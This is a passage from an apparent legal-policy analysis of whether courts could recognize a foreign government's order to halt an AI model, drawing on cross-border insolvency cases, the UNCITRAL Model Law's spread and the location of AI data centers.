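Developers would raise their other objections under public policy. The strength of those objections would depend on what the order said. The cases are only an approximate guide because no court appears to have ruled on a foreign AI halt order.

A speech objection would be strong in the United States if a foreign government halted a model because of its output, such as statements about that country's leaders. The SPEECH Act of 2010 already stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments unless they meet American standards of free speech. The objection would be weaker against an order to stop a system that had broken into other companies' computers, because that order would be based on the system's conduct. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that computer code is speech, but upheld an injunction against publishing a program that unlocked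 DVDs because the injunction was aimed at what the program did. A developer could still argue that a total shutdown also silences lawful uses. That would be a reason to narrow the order, but it probably wouldn't make the order "manifestly contrary" to public policy.

The property objection to a temporary halt looks weak. Recognition already stops creditors from collecting debts that American courts have upheld, and judges do not regard that as offensive. The objection would be stronger if the order required the developer to delete its weights, because deletion can't be undone and could destroy most of the company's value. *Qimonda* suggests that customers might have a better case than the developer, since they would lose rights they had paid for even though they had done nothing wrong. But a judge could protect them by balancing interests and attaching conditions, without rejecting the foreign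 order altogether.

Due process is probably the most useful objection for a developer, because fair procedure is one of the few things judges examine. The lack of a hearing before the order would not be enough on its own to defeat recognition. The House bill would also make an American developer comply first and argue afterwards, so if Congress passed it, an American judge could hardly treat the same sequence abroad as repugnant. Some secret evidence would not necessarily defeat recognition either, given the sealed files in *Fairfield Sentry*. An order that could not be appealed to an independent body would be much more vulnerable. In *Metcalfe*, the American judge enforced the Canadian releases partly because a Canadian appeal court had reviewed them. In 2010, an English judge doubted that a Liberian liquidator would obtain recognition, partly because of the condition of Liberia's courts.

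The objection in *Toft* would arise if the issuing state wanted more than a shutdown. Investigators would want the system's logs, which may contain users' private conversations. A foreign order requiring an American cloud company to hand these over could conflict with the same privacy statutes that blocked the German administrator's request. An order requiring the company only to stop the system and preserve the logs would mostly avoid this problem, and investigators could request the contents later through existing channels for criminal evidence.

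## Can a government's emergency measure already be recognized as an insolvency proceeding?

Insolvency law lets a court recognize only a "foreign proceeding," and an order to stop an AI model does not fit the definition, so a developer may never need to raise other objections. But governments sometimes start insolvency cases, usually against banks and insurers, and foreign courts have recognized some of them. A state might therefore try to take over an AI developer under insolvency law and ask other countries to recognize the takeover.

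### What counts as a foreign proceeding

Jones Day's *Chapter 15 Recognition Limited to Foreign Insolvency, Liquidation, or Restructuring Proceedings* sets out the American definition, every part of which a case must satisfy. It must be a collective judicial or administrative proceeding in a foreign country, under a law relating to insolvency or adjustment of debt. A foreign court must control or supervise the debtor's assets and affairs, and the purpose must be reorganization or liquidation. An interim proceeding can qualify. The Model Law's definition is almost the same but lacks the words "adjustment of debt", which later mattered in Singapore.

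A halt order from the Secretary of Homeland Security would probably not be denied recognition merely because no judge signed it. According to UNCITRAL, the term "foreign court" includes administrative bodies, because in some countries they run insolvencies. In *Ashapura Minechem*, for example, an American court recognized a case before an Indian government board that dealt with failing industrial companies.

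The order would fail the other tests:

- **Collective.** The case should deal with substantially all of the debtor's assets and debts. Creditors would typically get notice, a chance to file claims and a fair distribution. A halt order has nothing to do with what the developer owes or to whom.
- **Under a law relating to insolvency.** The AI Kill Switch Act has no rules about companies that cannot pay their debts. A legislature could put a halt power inside its insolvency statute, and some courts might accept that as enough for this one test.
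- **Control of assets and affairs.** Courts are fairly relaxed about how much control is needed, and managers can even stay in charge under supervision. But the control has to cover both the assets and the affairs. A halt order gives officials power over one system and leaves the company's bank accounts, contracts and other products alone.
- **Reorganization or liquidation.** The purpose of a halt order is to end a danger, and the developer may carry on its business afterwards. UNCITRAL warns that even a case about a company's assets can fail this test if the person in charge may only preserve them.

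### Four cases in which the state stepped in

On 1 November 2007 the Swiss Federal Banking Commission put the brokerage Tradex Swiss into bankruptcy by decree, after a Massachusetts court had threatened to appoint a receiver unless bankruptcy proceedings began by 12 November. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Tradex Requirements and Limitations of Chapter 15's Nonmain Recognition* (2008), some of Tradex's creditors filed for its liquidation in the United States on 7 November. About three weeks later, Tradex's Swiss representatives asked for recognition and tried to take control of the American assets.

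In *In Re Tradex Swiss AG*, Rosenthal wrote that the central question was whether the Swiss commission's action was a foreign proceeding. He decided that it was, because the commission supervised the liquidation of brokerages and so counted as a foreign court. But according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *In re Tradex Swiss AG*, he recognized the case only as a non-main proceeding, because Tradex's centre of main interests was in the United States, and he let the American liquidation continue. Recognition therefore did not give the commission control of the American case.

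The ENNIA case went better for the regulator. ENNIA was the largest insurer in Curaçao, and many people there depended on it for their pensions. The central bank of Curaçao and St. Maarten revoked ENNIA's licence over doubts about its solvency, according to Davis Polk's *Historic chapter 15 recognition of ENNIA's restructuring proceedings in Curaçao*. On 4 July 2018 a local court declared "emergency regulations" at the central bank's request. This gave the central bank control of the company, according to Patterson Belknap's *Due Process in Chapter 15* (2019).

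ENNIA's representative petitioned in New York on 25 September. Judge Glenn, who had also decided *Metcalfe*, recognized the case as a foreign main proceeding on 20 December, despite an objection from ENNIA's owner. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Insurance Rehabilitation in Curaçao Given Foreign Main Recognition in New York* concludes from the ruling that neither court supervision nor creditor participation is indispensable. Glenn found that removing the managers so abruptly did not conflict with American policy, because regulators in Delaware, Ohio and Wisconsin can also seize an insurer's assets without a hearing. Lowenthal (2019) reports in *Case Summaries* that the court let ENNIA take control of an American investment account in January 2019, finding that its need for the money outweighed the shareholder's concerns.

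De Brauw, a law firm that advised the central bank, calls this the first recognition of an emergency regulation under Chapter 15. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI emergency, since a government body quickly took over a company and a foreign court accepted the result. However, recognition came 86 days after the petition. The central bank had intervened because it doubted that ENNIA could pay. Because an insurer's policyholders are creditors, protecting the public and protecting creditors were largely the same task, but they would be different tasks at an AI developer.

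Agrokor was Croatia's largest privately owned company. As it neared collapse in 2017, parliament passed a law creating an "extraordinary administration" for businesses important to the whole economy. An English court recognized the Agrokor case that year. Opponents argued that the law's true purpose was to protect the Croatian economy. The judge replied that the law served both that purpose and the company's reorganization, and that the two were compatible. He also accepted that the Croatian court could exercise its control indirectly, through the administrator. In 2018, Judge Glenn recognized the Croatian case for nine companies in the group.

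A government may therefore have a public purpose as well as an insolvency purpose. But the Croatian procedure was open only to companies that were insolvent or about to be, and later English judges have stressed this limit.

The Stanford case shows what happens when a proceeding lacks an insolvency purpose. Stanford International Bank, registered in Antigua, ran a fraud of about $7 billion. In February 2009, a Texas court appointed a receiver for the bank at the request of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A few weeks later, an Antiguan court put the bank into liquidation for breaking regulatory rules. The American receiver and the Antiguan liquidators both applied for recognition in London.

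The English judge refused to recognize the receivership because the SEC had intervened to stop the fraud and prevent further harm to investors, and the receiver's task was neither to reorganize the bank nor to sell its assets for all its creditors. He recognized the Antiguan liquidation instead. The formal ground for the liquidation order was the bank's regulatory misconduct, but the statute also covered insolvency, and he inferred that the bank's insolvency was one reason for the order. The appeal court agreed with him on both the receivership and the liquidation.

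In 2012 a federal court in Texas said it would have called the same receivership collective, because the receivership was for the benefit of all the defrauded investors and creditors. The court did not have to decide the point, but the disagreement shows how uncertain the outcome can be for a regulator that has intervened mainly to stop harm, even when the company is plainly insolvent.

### Can a solvent company qualify?

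Many AI developers that a government might want to halt would be solvent, and courts disagree about whether a solvent company's liquidation can be a foreign proceeding. The dispute is over whether "insolvency" describes only the law that governs the case or also the company's financial condition.

In *Betcorp* (2009), a Nevada bankruptcy judge recognized the voluntary liquidation of a solvent Australian company. The Australian Corporations Act governs a company's whole life, including its insolvency, so he considered it a law relating to insolvency even when a solvent company used it. The liquidator was realizing assets for all creditors, and anyone aggrieved by his decisions could go to an Australian court. A court in New South Wales later reasoned similarly about a liquidation in Singapore.

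An English judge rejected this reading in a case about Sturgeon, a Bermuda investment fund for Japanese investors. The fund's managers had changed its rules so that most shareholders lost their vote on closing it. The shareholders' other way to cash out would have taken 40 years. A Bermuda court found this unfair and ordered the fund's liquidation, although the fund had net assets of almost $39 million. In May 2019 an English judge recognized the liquidation after hearing only the liquidators' side.

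One of the fund's directors challenged the recognition, and Briggs ended it in *In the Matter of Sturgeon Central Asia Balanced Fund Ltd*. He held that, to be recognized, a proceeding must aim to resolve insolvency or severe financial distress. The Model Law exists to protect creditors, he reasoned, whereas this liquidation would return money to shareholders. He thought *Betcorp* had taken "a wrong turn". The liquidators had warned that courts would have to investigate every company's finances, but he expected the answer to be obvious in the vast majority of cases. UNCITRAL's revised guide supports his view, since it places the winding-up of a solvent company outside the Model Law.

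Singapore's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. Ascentra, a Cayman Islands company that sold health and beauty products, had gone into liquidation after its shareholders fell out. Its liquidators certified that it was solvent. They wanted powers in Singapore to pursue companies they believed held its money. The lower court had followed *Sturgeon* and refused recognition.

Chief Justice Menon (2023), in *Ascentra Holdings, Inc (in official liquidation) and others v SPGK Pte Ltd*, reversed that decision. Singapore's parliament had copied "adjustment of debt" from the American code, and he inferred that it wanted to cover reorganizations that solvent companies can use. He also thought applicants should not have to prove insolvency, perhaps under foreign law, at a stage that should be simple. The lower court had worried that any lawsuit under a statute with an insolvency chapter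 might then qualify. Menon answered that the other parts of the definition would exclude such cases, and he checked separately that Ascentra's liquidation dealt with all its creditors. If a stay would be unfair to a solvent company's creditors, a judge could lift it. In a second judgment with the same title, Menon (2024), the court considered conditions on the recognition.

Even an American court will refuse to recognize a solvent company's case if nobody is really liquidating the company. Global Cord Blood was registered in the Cayman Islands, based in Hong Kong and traded on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2022 its management agreed to transfer more than $600 million to a start-up and another entity. A shareholder called the deal a fraud and petitioned a Cayman court to block it and remove the board, asking for a winding-up only as an alternative.

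In September the Cayman court appointed provisional liquidators, officials who hold a company's property while the court decides whether to wind it up. The court suspended the board's powers, froze debt collection and told the liquidators to investigate and protect the assets. They could have started a full winding-up but never did. In October they asked a New York bankruptcy court for recognition, hoping to question witnesses and gather evidence.

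Judge Jones refused recognition in December. According to Jones Day, he accepted that Cayman company law relates to insolvency. But creditors had received no notice and had no standing to take part, and nobody had tried to identify or pay their claims. The liquidators argued that they were acting for the whole company and that a solvent company could pay everyone anyway. Jones found that every earlier case had treated creditor involvement as the main mark of a collective proceeding. He also found that "the mere possibility that a liquidation could occur down the road" did not make liquidation the purpose of the proceeding. He feared that granting recognition would let any foreign company that lost money to a dishonest director come to an American bankruptcy court. He left the liquidators free to apply again.

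### Winding up an AI developer in the public interest

Some governments can already ask a court to close a solvent company. In Britain, section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a minister petition for a winding-up that appears "expedient in the public interest", and the court can grant the petition if doing so is just and equitable. Ministers have used the power mostly against investment scams and similar frauds. The court can appoint a provisional liquidator while the petition is pending.

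Suppose country A has a similar law. A solvent developer registered and run there has lost control of a model on rented servers in Virginia, Singapore and England. The government of country A petitions to wind up the developer, and a judge appoints a provisional liquidator the same evening. The liquidator replaces the directors, takes over the passwords and tells the engineers to shut the model down.

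Much of this could be done without a foreign court. The developer's staff and its contracts with cloud companies are now under the liquidator's authority, and a cloud company may simply follow its customer's instructions. Recognition matters if the cloud company doubts the liquidator's authority, if a former director gives it contrary instructions, or if the engineers with access are abroad and refuse to cooperate. In the United States, recognition of a main proceeding would also let the liquidator run the developer's American business.

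No court appears to have ruled on such a case. The table applies the decisions above and assumes that the developer's centre of main interests is in country A.

| Court asked for recognition | Provisional liquidator told only to secure the company and stop the model | Full liquidation in which all creditors can claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably refuses, as in *Global Cord Blood* | Probably recognizes, as in *Betcorp* |
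| Singapore | Probably refuses, because the case is not collective | Probably recognizes, as in *Ascentra* |
| England | Refuses while the developer is solvent, as in *Sturgeon* | Refuses while the developer is solvent, as in *Sturgeon* |

In cases that fall between the two columns, the government could improve its chances by having a minister request winding-up as the main remedy, which the shareholder in *Global Cord Blood* treated as a fallback. The minister could also have the provisional liquidator notify creditors from the first day. An American judge might then see the appointment as a step towards a real liquidation and grant interim relief.

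This would work only if the government meant to liquidate the developer, which is a drastic way to stop one model. Officials can lift a halt order once the danger has passed. A court can also dismiss a provisional liquidator, but by then customers may have left, lenders may have called in their loans and key staff may have resigned. If the developer has property worth $10 billion and debts of $500 million, all its creditors would have been paid anyway, so the stay would only delay them.

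Liquidation could even spread the danger, because a liquidator has to sell the company's property, including the model's weights. Creditors would need only the first $500 million of the proceeds. Shareholders would get what remained after costs, so they would want the highest price, whatever the buyer planned to do with the model. The court in country A could forbid the sale or attach safety conditions, but it would then be regulating AI through a liquidation.

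### Why a disguised halt order invites refusal

A government might start a liquidation it doesn't intend to finish, just to get the provisional liquidator recognized abroad, but a foreign judge could detect this. American courts examine the orders in the particular case as well as the statute behind it, and these orders would require the liquidator to stop a model and contain little about debts. The minister would probably also have stated the real reason publicly.

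A government that hid the purpose of its measure could lose recognition, perhaps after cloud companies had already acted on it. English courts require full and frank disclosure from anyone who seeks recognition, partly because the other side is often absent. In *Cherkasov*, the liquidator of a Russian company did not mention that the British government had refused to help with related criminal proceedings in Russia because it thought helping might harm British sovereignty or security. The court cancelled the recognition retroactively. But a government that disclosed its purpose would have trouble showing that the purpose was liquidation.

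A judge who realized that the liquidation was really an emergency measure could also refuse recognition under the public policy exception. Courts generally refuse to enforce another state's tax, penal or regulatory laws, as the House of Lords did in *Government of India v Taylor* (1955) when it kept an Indian tax claim out of an English liquidation. An open request for help with an emergency would at least let the judge consider the danger on its merits, if local law gave the court power to act. A few political liquidations might also make judges less willing to recognize ordinary foreign insolvencies on the documents alone.

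The route is more honest, and much more likely to work, when the developer is insolvent. A state could follow Croatia and pass a law for failing AI developers that puts an administrator in charge, deals with all the creditors and also requires dangerous systems to stay off. *Agrokor* suggests that an English court could accept a law with both purposes, and *ENNIA* suggests that an American court could accept a regulator in control. A serious incident might itself make the developer insolvent, through damages claims and lost customers, but that could take months, and the emergency would probably be over by then.

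## Which countries take part, and why do they cooperate?

Courts can't use insolvency law to enforce a halt order against a financially healthy developer without liquidating it, so a government that wanted its orders enforced abroad would need other legislatures to pass a new statute. The history of the Model Law suggests how slowly such statutes spread and which governments would decline to adopt them.

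### Sixty-five jurisdictions in 29 years

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in May 1997, and the first legislatures enacted it in 2000. UNCITRAL's status page now lists 62 states in 65 jurisdictions. The second number is higher because the United Kingdom has three entries (Great Britain, the British Virgin Islands and Gibraltar) and the United Arab Emirates has two, for financial zones with their own courts. Adding up the enactment years on the page gives these totals:

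| End of year | Jurisdictions that had enacted the Model Law |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 3 |
| 2005 | 10 |
| 2010 | 19 |
| 2015 | 45 |
| 2020 | 59 |
| 2025 | 65 |

The United States was the ninth jurisdiction to adopt the UNCITRAL Model Law, in October 2005, according to the UN Information Service's *United States Adopts UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency* (2005).

Much of the growth between 2010 and 2015 came from OHADA, an organization of mostly French-speaking African states that share their business law. On 10 September 2015 it adopted a uniform act on insolvency that counts as an enactment in all 17 member states. Without OHADA the total would be 48 jurisdictions, or fewer than two new ones a year since 1997. If a text on AI halt orders appeared in 2027 and spread as fast as the Model Law did, three countries would have enacted it by 2030 and ten by 2035.

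The official count of jurisdictions that have enacted the Model Law lags because UNCITRAL adds an enactment only when somebody informs it. The UN Information Service's *25 years of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency* (2022) gave 55 in May 2022, and a release from the same service that December gave 56, but the current list implies 63 by the end of that year. The delay does little harm in insolvency, where a foreign representative hires local lawyers who know the statute. Officials with a few hours to stop an AI system would need to know already which states had joined.

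The newest members, Belize and Malaysia, both joined in 2025. Malaysia's lower house passed its bill in July and the Senate followed on 9 September, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dewan Negara Passes Cross-Border Insolvency Bill 2025* (2025). The bill covers only companies, although a deputy minister said the government might later extend it to individuals.

Some very large economies have not adopted the Model Law. Gurrea-Martinez, in *The Implementation of the Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency*, names China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Russia, and asks whether the law suits emerging economies. Atkins and Bretag, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, offer two explanations for slow adoption in Asia. Many governments there worry about sovereignty and prefer bilateral arrangements. Civil-law countries, whose judges work mainly from detailed codes, are also less used to giving judges as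 much discretion as the Model Law does. Atkins and Bretag think the second reason has slowed adoption in the European Union too.

A country that is missing from the list may still help foreign courts. Germany recognizes many foreign cases under its own insolvency code, and China's 2006 bankruptcy law allows recognition under a treaty or where the other country would do the same. But the foreign representative has to learn a different set of rules for each country, which is the problem the Model Law was meant to solve.

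### What legislatures changed

The Model Law does not require reciprocity, so a state can help another that would not help it in return. An American court can recognize a Russian or Chinese insolvency even though neither country has enacted the Model Law. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused a Russian petition concerning a banker because the banker no longer lived or did business in Russia.

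Five jurisdictions added a reciprocity condition to the Model Law: South Africa, Mexico, the British Virgin Islands, Romania and Mauritius. South Africa's is the strictest. Its cross-border statute applies only to countries that a minister designates, and Atkins and Bretag report that no minister has designated any. South Africa was among the first three states to enact the Model Law and still counts in UNCITRAL's total, yet foreign representatives cannot use its statute. The number of enactments is therefore not a reliable measure of cooperation. UNCITRAL cautions that its list is only indicative, because states may depart from the text.

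Other legislatures left the word "manifestly" out of the public policy exception, which might give their judges more room to refuse. Gurrea-Martinez lists Canada, Chile, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among these countries. But Singapore's international commercial court decided in 2024, in a case about the Indonesian airline Garuda, that the omission does not make refusal easier. The court listed objections that might succeed, including bad faith by the representative, relief that local law prohibits, and a failure to give creditors due process.

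At a UNCITRAL meeting in Vienna in December 2025, delegates from emerging economies asked for a clearer distinction between public policy, a legal concept that can justify refusal, and a government's general policies, which cannot. The distinction would matter more for AI halt orders, because a government that has spent years attracting data centers has a policy reason to keep them running and would be tempted to call it public policy.

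States also differ on which date they use to determine a debtor's COMI. American and Singaporean courts use the date of the request for recognition, English courts the start of the foreign case, and Australian courts the date of the hearing. If a company moved its management in the middle of its insolvency, its foreign case could therefore be recognised as a main proceeding in England but not in Australia, and no international court exists to settle the difference.

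### Where the AI computers are

For a halt order, the most important members are the states where the computers are. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, inventoried data centers to estimate their emissions and found 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, 67 percent of it in the United States. If companies carry out their published plans, the total will reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 93 percent in the ten largest national markets.

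The table lists states that the study discusses as hosts. It gives capacity for only the first three, so the others are in alphabetical order. The Model Law entries come from UNCITRAL's status page and the September edition of its overview table, which records no enactment for China, India or the Netherlands (UNCITRAL, 2026).

| State | AI data centers | Model Law enacted? | Local terms |
|---|---|---|---|
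| United States | 9.2 GW in 2024, 35.3 GW planned by 2030 | Yes, 2005 | Automatic stay |
| China | 2.5 GW by 2030 | No | Treaty or reciprocity |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 GW by 2030 | Yes, 2006 (Great Britain) | Automatic stay, but the Gibbs rule protects debts under English law |
| India | Electricity use up 9.7-fold by 2030 | No | No Model Law procedure |
| Japan | Emissions up 3.8-fold by 2030 | Yes, 2000 | No automatic stay; "manifestly" omitted |
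| Malaysia | Electricity use up 8.1-fold by 2030 | Yes, 2025 | Companies only |
| Netherlands | Electricity use up 67 percent by 2030 | No | EU regulation for cases from other member states |
| Singapore | Electricity use up 58 percent by 2030 | Yes, 2017 | Companies only; "manifestly" omitted |
| South Korea | With China, 13 percent of AI electricity use in 2024 | Yes, 2006 | No automatic stay; "manifestly" omitted |

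Most AI computing will be in states that have enacted the Model Law, because the United States and the United Kingdom alone account for about three quarters of planned capacity. Nearly all of that capacity is American, which makes the majority less reassuring. Of the 13.2 gigawatts planned elsewhere, China has almost a fifth.

By other measures, the United States has a similar share and China a larger one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that about 75 percent of supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China in March 2025. *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, uses customs records to estimate that the United States has received 72 percent of new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. China's share of planned capacity for 2030 is only 5 percent, but Xie and colleagues relied on public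 documents, and Chinese operators may disclose less.

A computer's owner or user may be based in another country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government can often reach a server in Singapore through its American owner, without going to a Singaporean court. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 24 percent of China's computing power will be in data centers abroad by the end of 2026, three quarters of it in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. If a Chinese company lost control of a model it was training in the Malaysian state of Johor, the Chinese government, by contrast, would need Malaysia's help to halt it.

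### How the European Union does without a request

Within the EU, a judgment opening an insolvency case takes effect in other member states as soon as it takes effect at home, without anybody applying for recognition. This rule comes from Regulation 2015/848, which has applied since June 2017 in every member state except Denmark. If the seafood exporter were Spanish and had its bank account in Frankfurt, the packaging supplier would lose the right to seize the money on the day the Spanish court acted. No German judge would hold a hearing, and the supplier might find out only when it tried to collect.

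The opening state's law also determines the effects, so the Spanish freeze would apply in Frankfurt. Under the Model Law, the exporter's administrator would instead face freezes that differ from country to country.

The regulation keeps several protections for the other states:

- A lender with a mortgage or similar right over property in another member state keeps that right.
- Local law governs the effect of the insolvency on employment contracts.
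- If the debtor has an establishment in a state, creditors can open a secondary case there, limited to the assets in that state.
- A state can refuse effects that are manifestly contrary to its public policy.

The Spanish administrator may collect assets in Germany but may not use force there. If somebody refuses to hand over the keys to a warehouse, a German court has to order the handover. Similarly, even an automatic AI halt order would depend on local officials if a data center's operator refused to comply.

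The regulation's preamble says that recognition rests on mutual trust, and that other courts should not scrutinize the first court's decision to open a case. The Court of Justice of the EU had already reached this conclusion under the previous regulation, in a dispute over Eurofood, an Irish subsidiary of the Italian food group Parmalat. An Irish court appointed a provisional liquidator for Eurofood in January 2004. In February a court in Parma opened an Italian case and declared that Eurofood's COMI was in Italy, so each court considered itself in charge.

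In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that the first court to open a main case prevails and that courts in other states may not review its jurisdiction. It also held that appointing a provisional liquidator can count as opening the case if it removes the company's managers from control, which favoured Ireland. A state could still refuse recognition if the first court had flagrantly breached a person's right to be heard.

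Shared rules and a common court support this kind of trust. All the courts apply the same test for jurisdiction, and the court opening a case must check that it meets the test and give its reasons. Creditors can challenge the decision in that court. An annex to the regulation lists the national procedures that qualify, so nobody has to argue about whether a case counts as an insolvency. The Court of Justice settles disagreements about the regulation's text. Gurrea-Martinez points out that the Model Law has no such common court.

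Britain's departure from the EU shows that member states' trust in each other's insolvency cases depends more on the shared arrangement than on the judges. Cases opened in England after the end of 2020 no longer take automatic effect in the EU, although English judges are as competent as they were before. A foreign representative from London now has to use whatever rules each member state has for cases from outside the EU.

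Halt orders from two countries would conflict less than the Irish and Italian insolvency rulings did in Eurofood, because a developer ordered to stop a model by both countries can obey both. The difficulty would come later, if one government lifted its order and the other did not. The EU could perhaps adapt its insolvency system to national halt orders, but member states have less need for such a system because the Commission can already restrict a general-purpose model across the whole EU market under the AI Act. The United States and China matter more, but they have no common court or shared list of accepted procedures.

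### Why help a foreign court at all?

Lawyers distinguish three approaches. Under territorialism, each country applies its own law to the assets inside its borders and uses them to pay whoever claims there. Under universalism, one court applies one law to the debtor's assets everywhere. No country has gone that far. The Model Law is based on modified universalism, under which there should preferably be one main case, in the country of the debtor's COMI. Other courts should assist that case but may protect local interests first.

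The usual argument for cooperating is that creditors as a group recover more. In the example of the company with ten creditors, however, the total is $60 million either way. Without cooperation, the two creditors in the second country get $10 million each and the other eight get $5 million each. Sharing equally gives every creditor $6 million, which moves $8 million from the two to the eight.

Creditors as a group gain from cooperation only if it preserves value. Suppose that without the seizures the company stays in business and is worth $80 million. Each creditor then gets $8 million. The local creditors lose $4 million in total and the others gain $24 million, so the group is $20 million better off. The second country's creditors still have a reason to object, because they are among those who lose money.

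In a later case, the roles would reverse. The company would be from the second country, whose creditors would gain $24 million while a few creditors abroad would lose $4 million. Over the two cases, each country would come out $20 million ahead. A court that let its own creditors keep the seized property would save them $4 million once, but might cost them $24 million if the other country retaliated. This reasoning fails for a country that hosts the assets of foreign companies but has few multinationals of its own, since it would seldom be the one to gain.

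Only five jurisdictions require reciprocity, which is some reason to doubt that legislatures act in the hope of receiving it. Governments seem to expect benefits even if nobody reciprocates. Foreign lenders may charge less, or lend where they otherwise would not, if they know that a failure will be orderly. According to Atkins and Bretag, the prospect of foreign investment was a key motive for New Zealand, and Singapore used its enactment to establish itself as an international restructuring centre. Atkins and Bretag now see trade protectionism and geopolitical rivalry making countries less inclined to cooperate.

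Judges mostly help because the statute tells them to. Their decisions on further relief, where they have a choice, are a better test of their attitude than the recognition rate. In Leong's count, American courts turned over local assets in 40 of 88 recognized cases, while a universalist would want turnover in nearly all of them. Many representatives never asked for turnover, so courts may have refused it in anywhere from zero to 55 percent of the cases.

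Weinberg Crocco found that courts seldom refused discretionary relief but often qualified it, which is roughly what modified universalism predicts. Consistently territorialist courts would have refused it more often, while consistently universalist ones would have relied less on the exceptions. Both studies cover only the United States, whose creditors benefit from foreign cooperation more often than most countries' do, so we can't tell from them how a country with less to gain would behave.

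### The Gibbs rule

England enacted the Model Law, but its courts still limit the effect of foreign insolvencies on contracts governed by English law. In an 1890 case, an English firm sued a French company over contracts to sell it copper. The company had gone into liquidation in France, and French law would have released it from the debt. The Court of Appeal held that French law could not discharge a contract governed by English law. Under the Gibbs rule, named after the English firm, a foreign reorganization binds a creditor who is owed a debt under English law only if the creditor submits to the foreign case.

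English courts still apply the Gibbs rule after adopting the Model Law. Under this rule, a foreign insolvency proceeding cannot discharge a debt governed by English law unless the creditor takes part in the proceeding. In 2017 an English court recognized the restructuring of the International Bank of Azerbaijan as a main proceeding, which stayed creditors' claims against the bank. The Russian bank Sberbank and another creditor were owed debts governed by English law and had not agreed to the restructuring plan. The Azerbaijani representative asked the court to extend the stay indefinitely, so that they could never collect. The High Court refused in 2018, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision that year, because a permanent stay would have had the same effect as discharging the debts.

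American judges take a different view of the Gibbs rule. In 2018, Judge Glenn enforced the Croatian settlement of Agrokor's debts in the United States, including debts governed by English law, despite the rule. Gurrea-Martinez argues that countries that have adopted the Model Law should not apply it, because a company with English-law debts cannot restructure all its debts in one procedure and has to pay for a second one in London.

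England has an interest in keeping its rule that a foreign court cannot rewrite the terms of a loan governed by English law. Lenders worldwide choose English law for their loans, and this rule is probably one reason. A country can evidently cooperate on insolvency procedure while protecting an industry that depends on its law. A state with a large data-center industry might do likewise, recognizing a foreign halt order in principle but holding that the order does not excuse a local cloud company from its contracts. The company would then have to either ignore the order or risk being sued by its customers, and most companies would wait for their own government to tell them what to do.

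### Would the same reasons work for a halt order?

The first difficulty is that the losses from a halt order fall largely on the receiving state. When a court stays a creditor, the creditor is mostly just paid later or recovers less of the debt. Stopping an AI system costs the receiving state's data center its revenue and may leave local hospitals and businesses without a service, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is spread over everyone who might have been harmed.

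Suppose a halt in Johor would cost Malaysian firms $50 million, and the AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected benefit of the halt is $1 billion, so it is worthwhile for the world as a whole. But Malaysia produces about 0.4 percent of the world's output. If the damage fell in proportion to output, Malaysia's share of the benefit would be $4 million, less than a tenth of what its firms would lose. The issuing state could offer compensation. Insolvency law does not need such payments because creditors can share the value that the stay preserves.

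A second difficulty is that the target may resist. An insolvent company's property pays for the lawyers who request the stay, whereas a developer that opposes a halt would spend its money fighting it. The developer could also lobby the receiving state's government with arguments about jobs, which a packaging supplier holding a $3 million judgment is in no position to do.

Reciprocity would probably be weaker too. Foreign companies file well over a hundred Chapter 15 petitions in a typical year, so a court that treats others badly can expect to notice the consequences. Halt orders would be rare, and a country that enforced another's order might wait decades before it needed the same help. Most of the leading developers and most of the computers are American, so the United States could enforce many of its own orders at home and through American cloud companies. Smaller states would need American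 courts far more often than the United States would need theirs, so threatening to stop recognizing American halt orders would give them little leverage in Washington.

The state issuing a halt order may also be a competitor. No American judge had to ask whether South Korea had opened Hanjin's case to damage American shipping. If the United States asked another government to shut down a Chinese company's model on safety grounds, China would certainly ask whether the real purpose was to slow a rival. A Chinese request about an American model would raise the same suspicion. Even an honest issuing state would have trouble proving its good faith, because the best evidence of danger might be test results that it or the developer wants to keep secret. It is usually much easier to show that a company hasn't paid its debts.

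But a sufficiently dangerous system threatens the receiving state directly. If the model in Johor instead had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, Malaysia, with about 34 million people, would face an expected loss of 34,000 of its own citizens. It could avoid this for $50 million, or less than $1,500 a life, so halting the model would be sensible even if no other country existed to return the favour. Competition would also matter less, since a rival's citizens would die too, and a government that suspected the issuing state's motives might still prefer to stop the system first and argue later.

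This argument is strong if governments agree on the danger, but that is the assumption most likely to fail. If Malaysian officials thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 10 million, the expected loss would be about three lives, and $50 million would seem too much to pay to avoid it. Insolvency judges can cooperate without agreeing on much, because the Model Law requires them only to check a few facts about the case. A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe would lead a state to enforce another's halt order only if it accepted the issuing state's assessment or could check it within hours.

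The common interest also covers fewer cases than a government might want. An attack like the one on Hugging Face injures one company and perhaps its users. Officials in a third country would have no special reason to bear a loss over it, beyond the hope of similar help one day. If states cooperated only on the gravest dangers, they would seldom use the procedure, and courts would have little chance to develop the routine that makes insolvency recognition quick. Judges learned to trust foreign courts through hundreds of ordinary bankruptcies, in which local creditors lost some money when the judges made mistakes.

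## How could a standing recognition regime for AI emergency orders be designed?

Insolvency judges learned case by case when to trust foreign courts. Governments cannot wait for hundreds of AI emergencies to build the same trust, so a standing recognition regime would have to settle much of this in advance. Any specific design is conjecture, but the Model Law offers a starting point for most of the choices.

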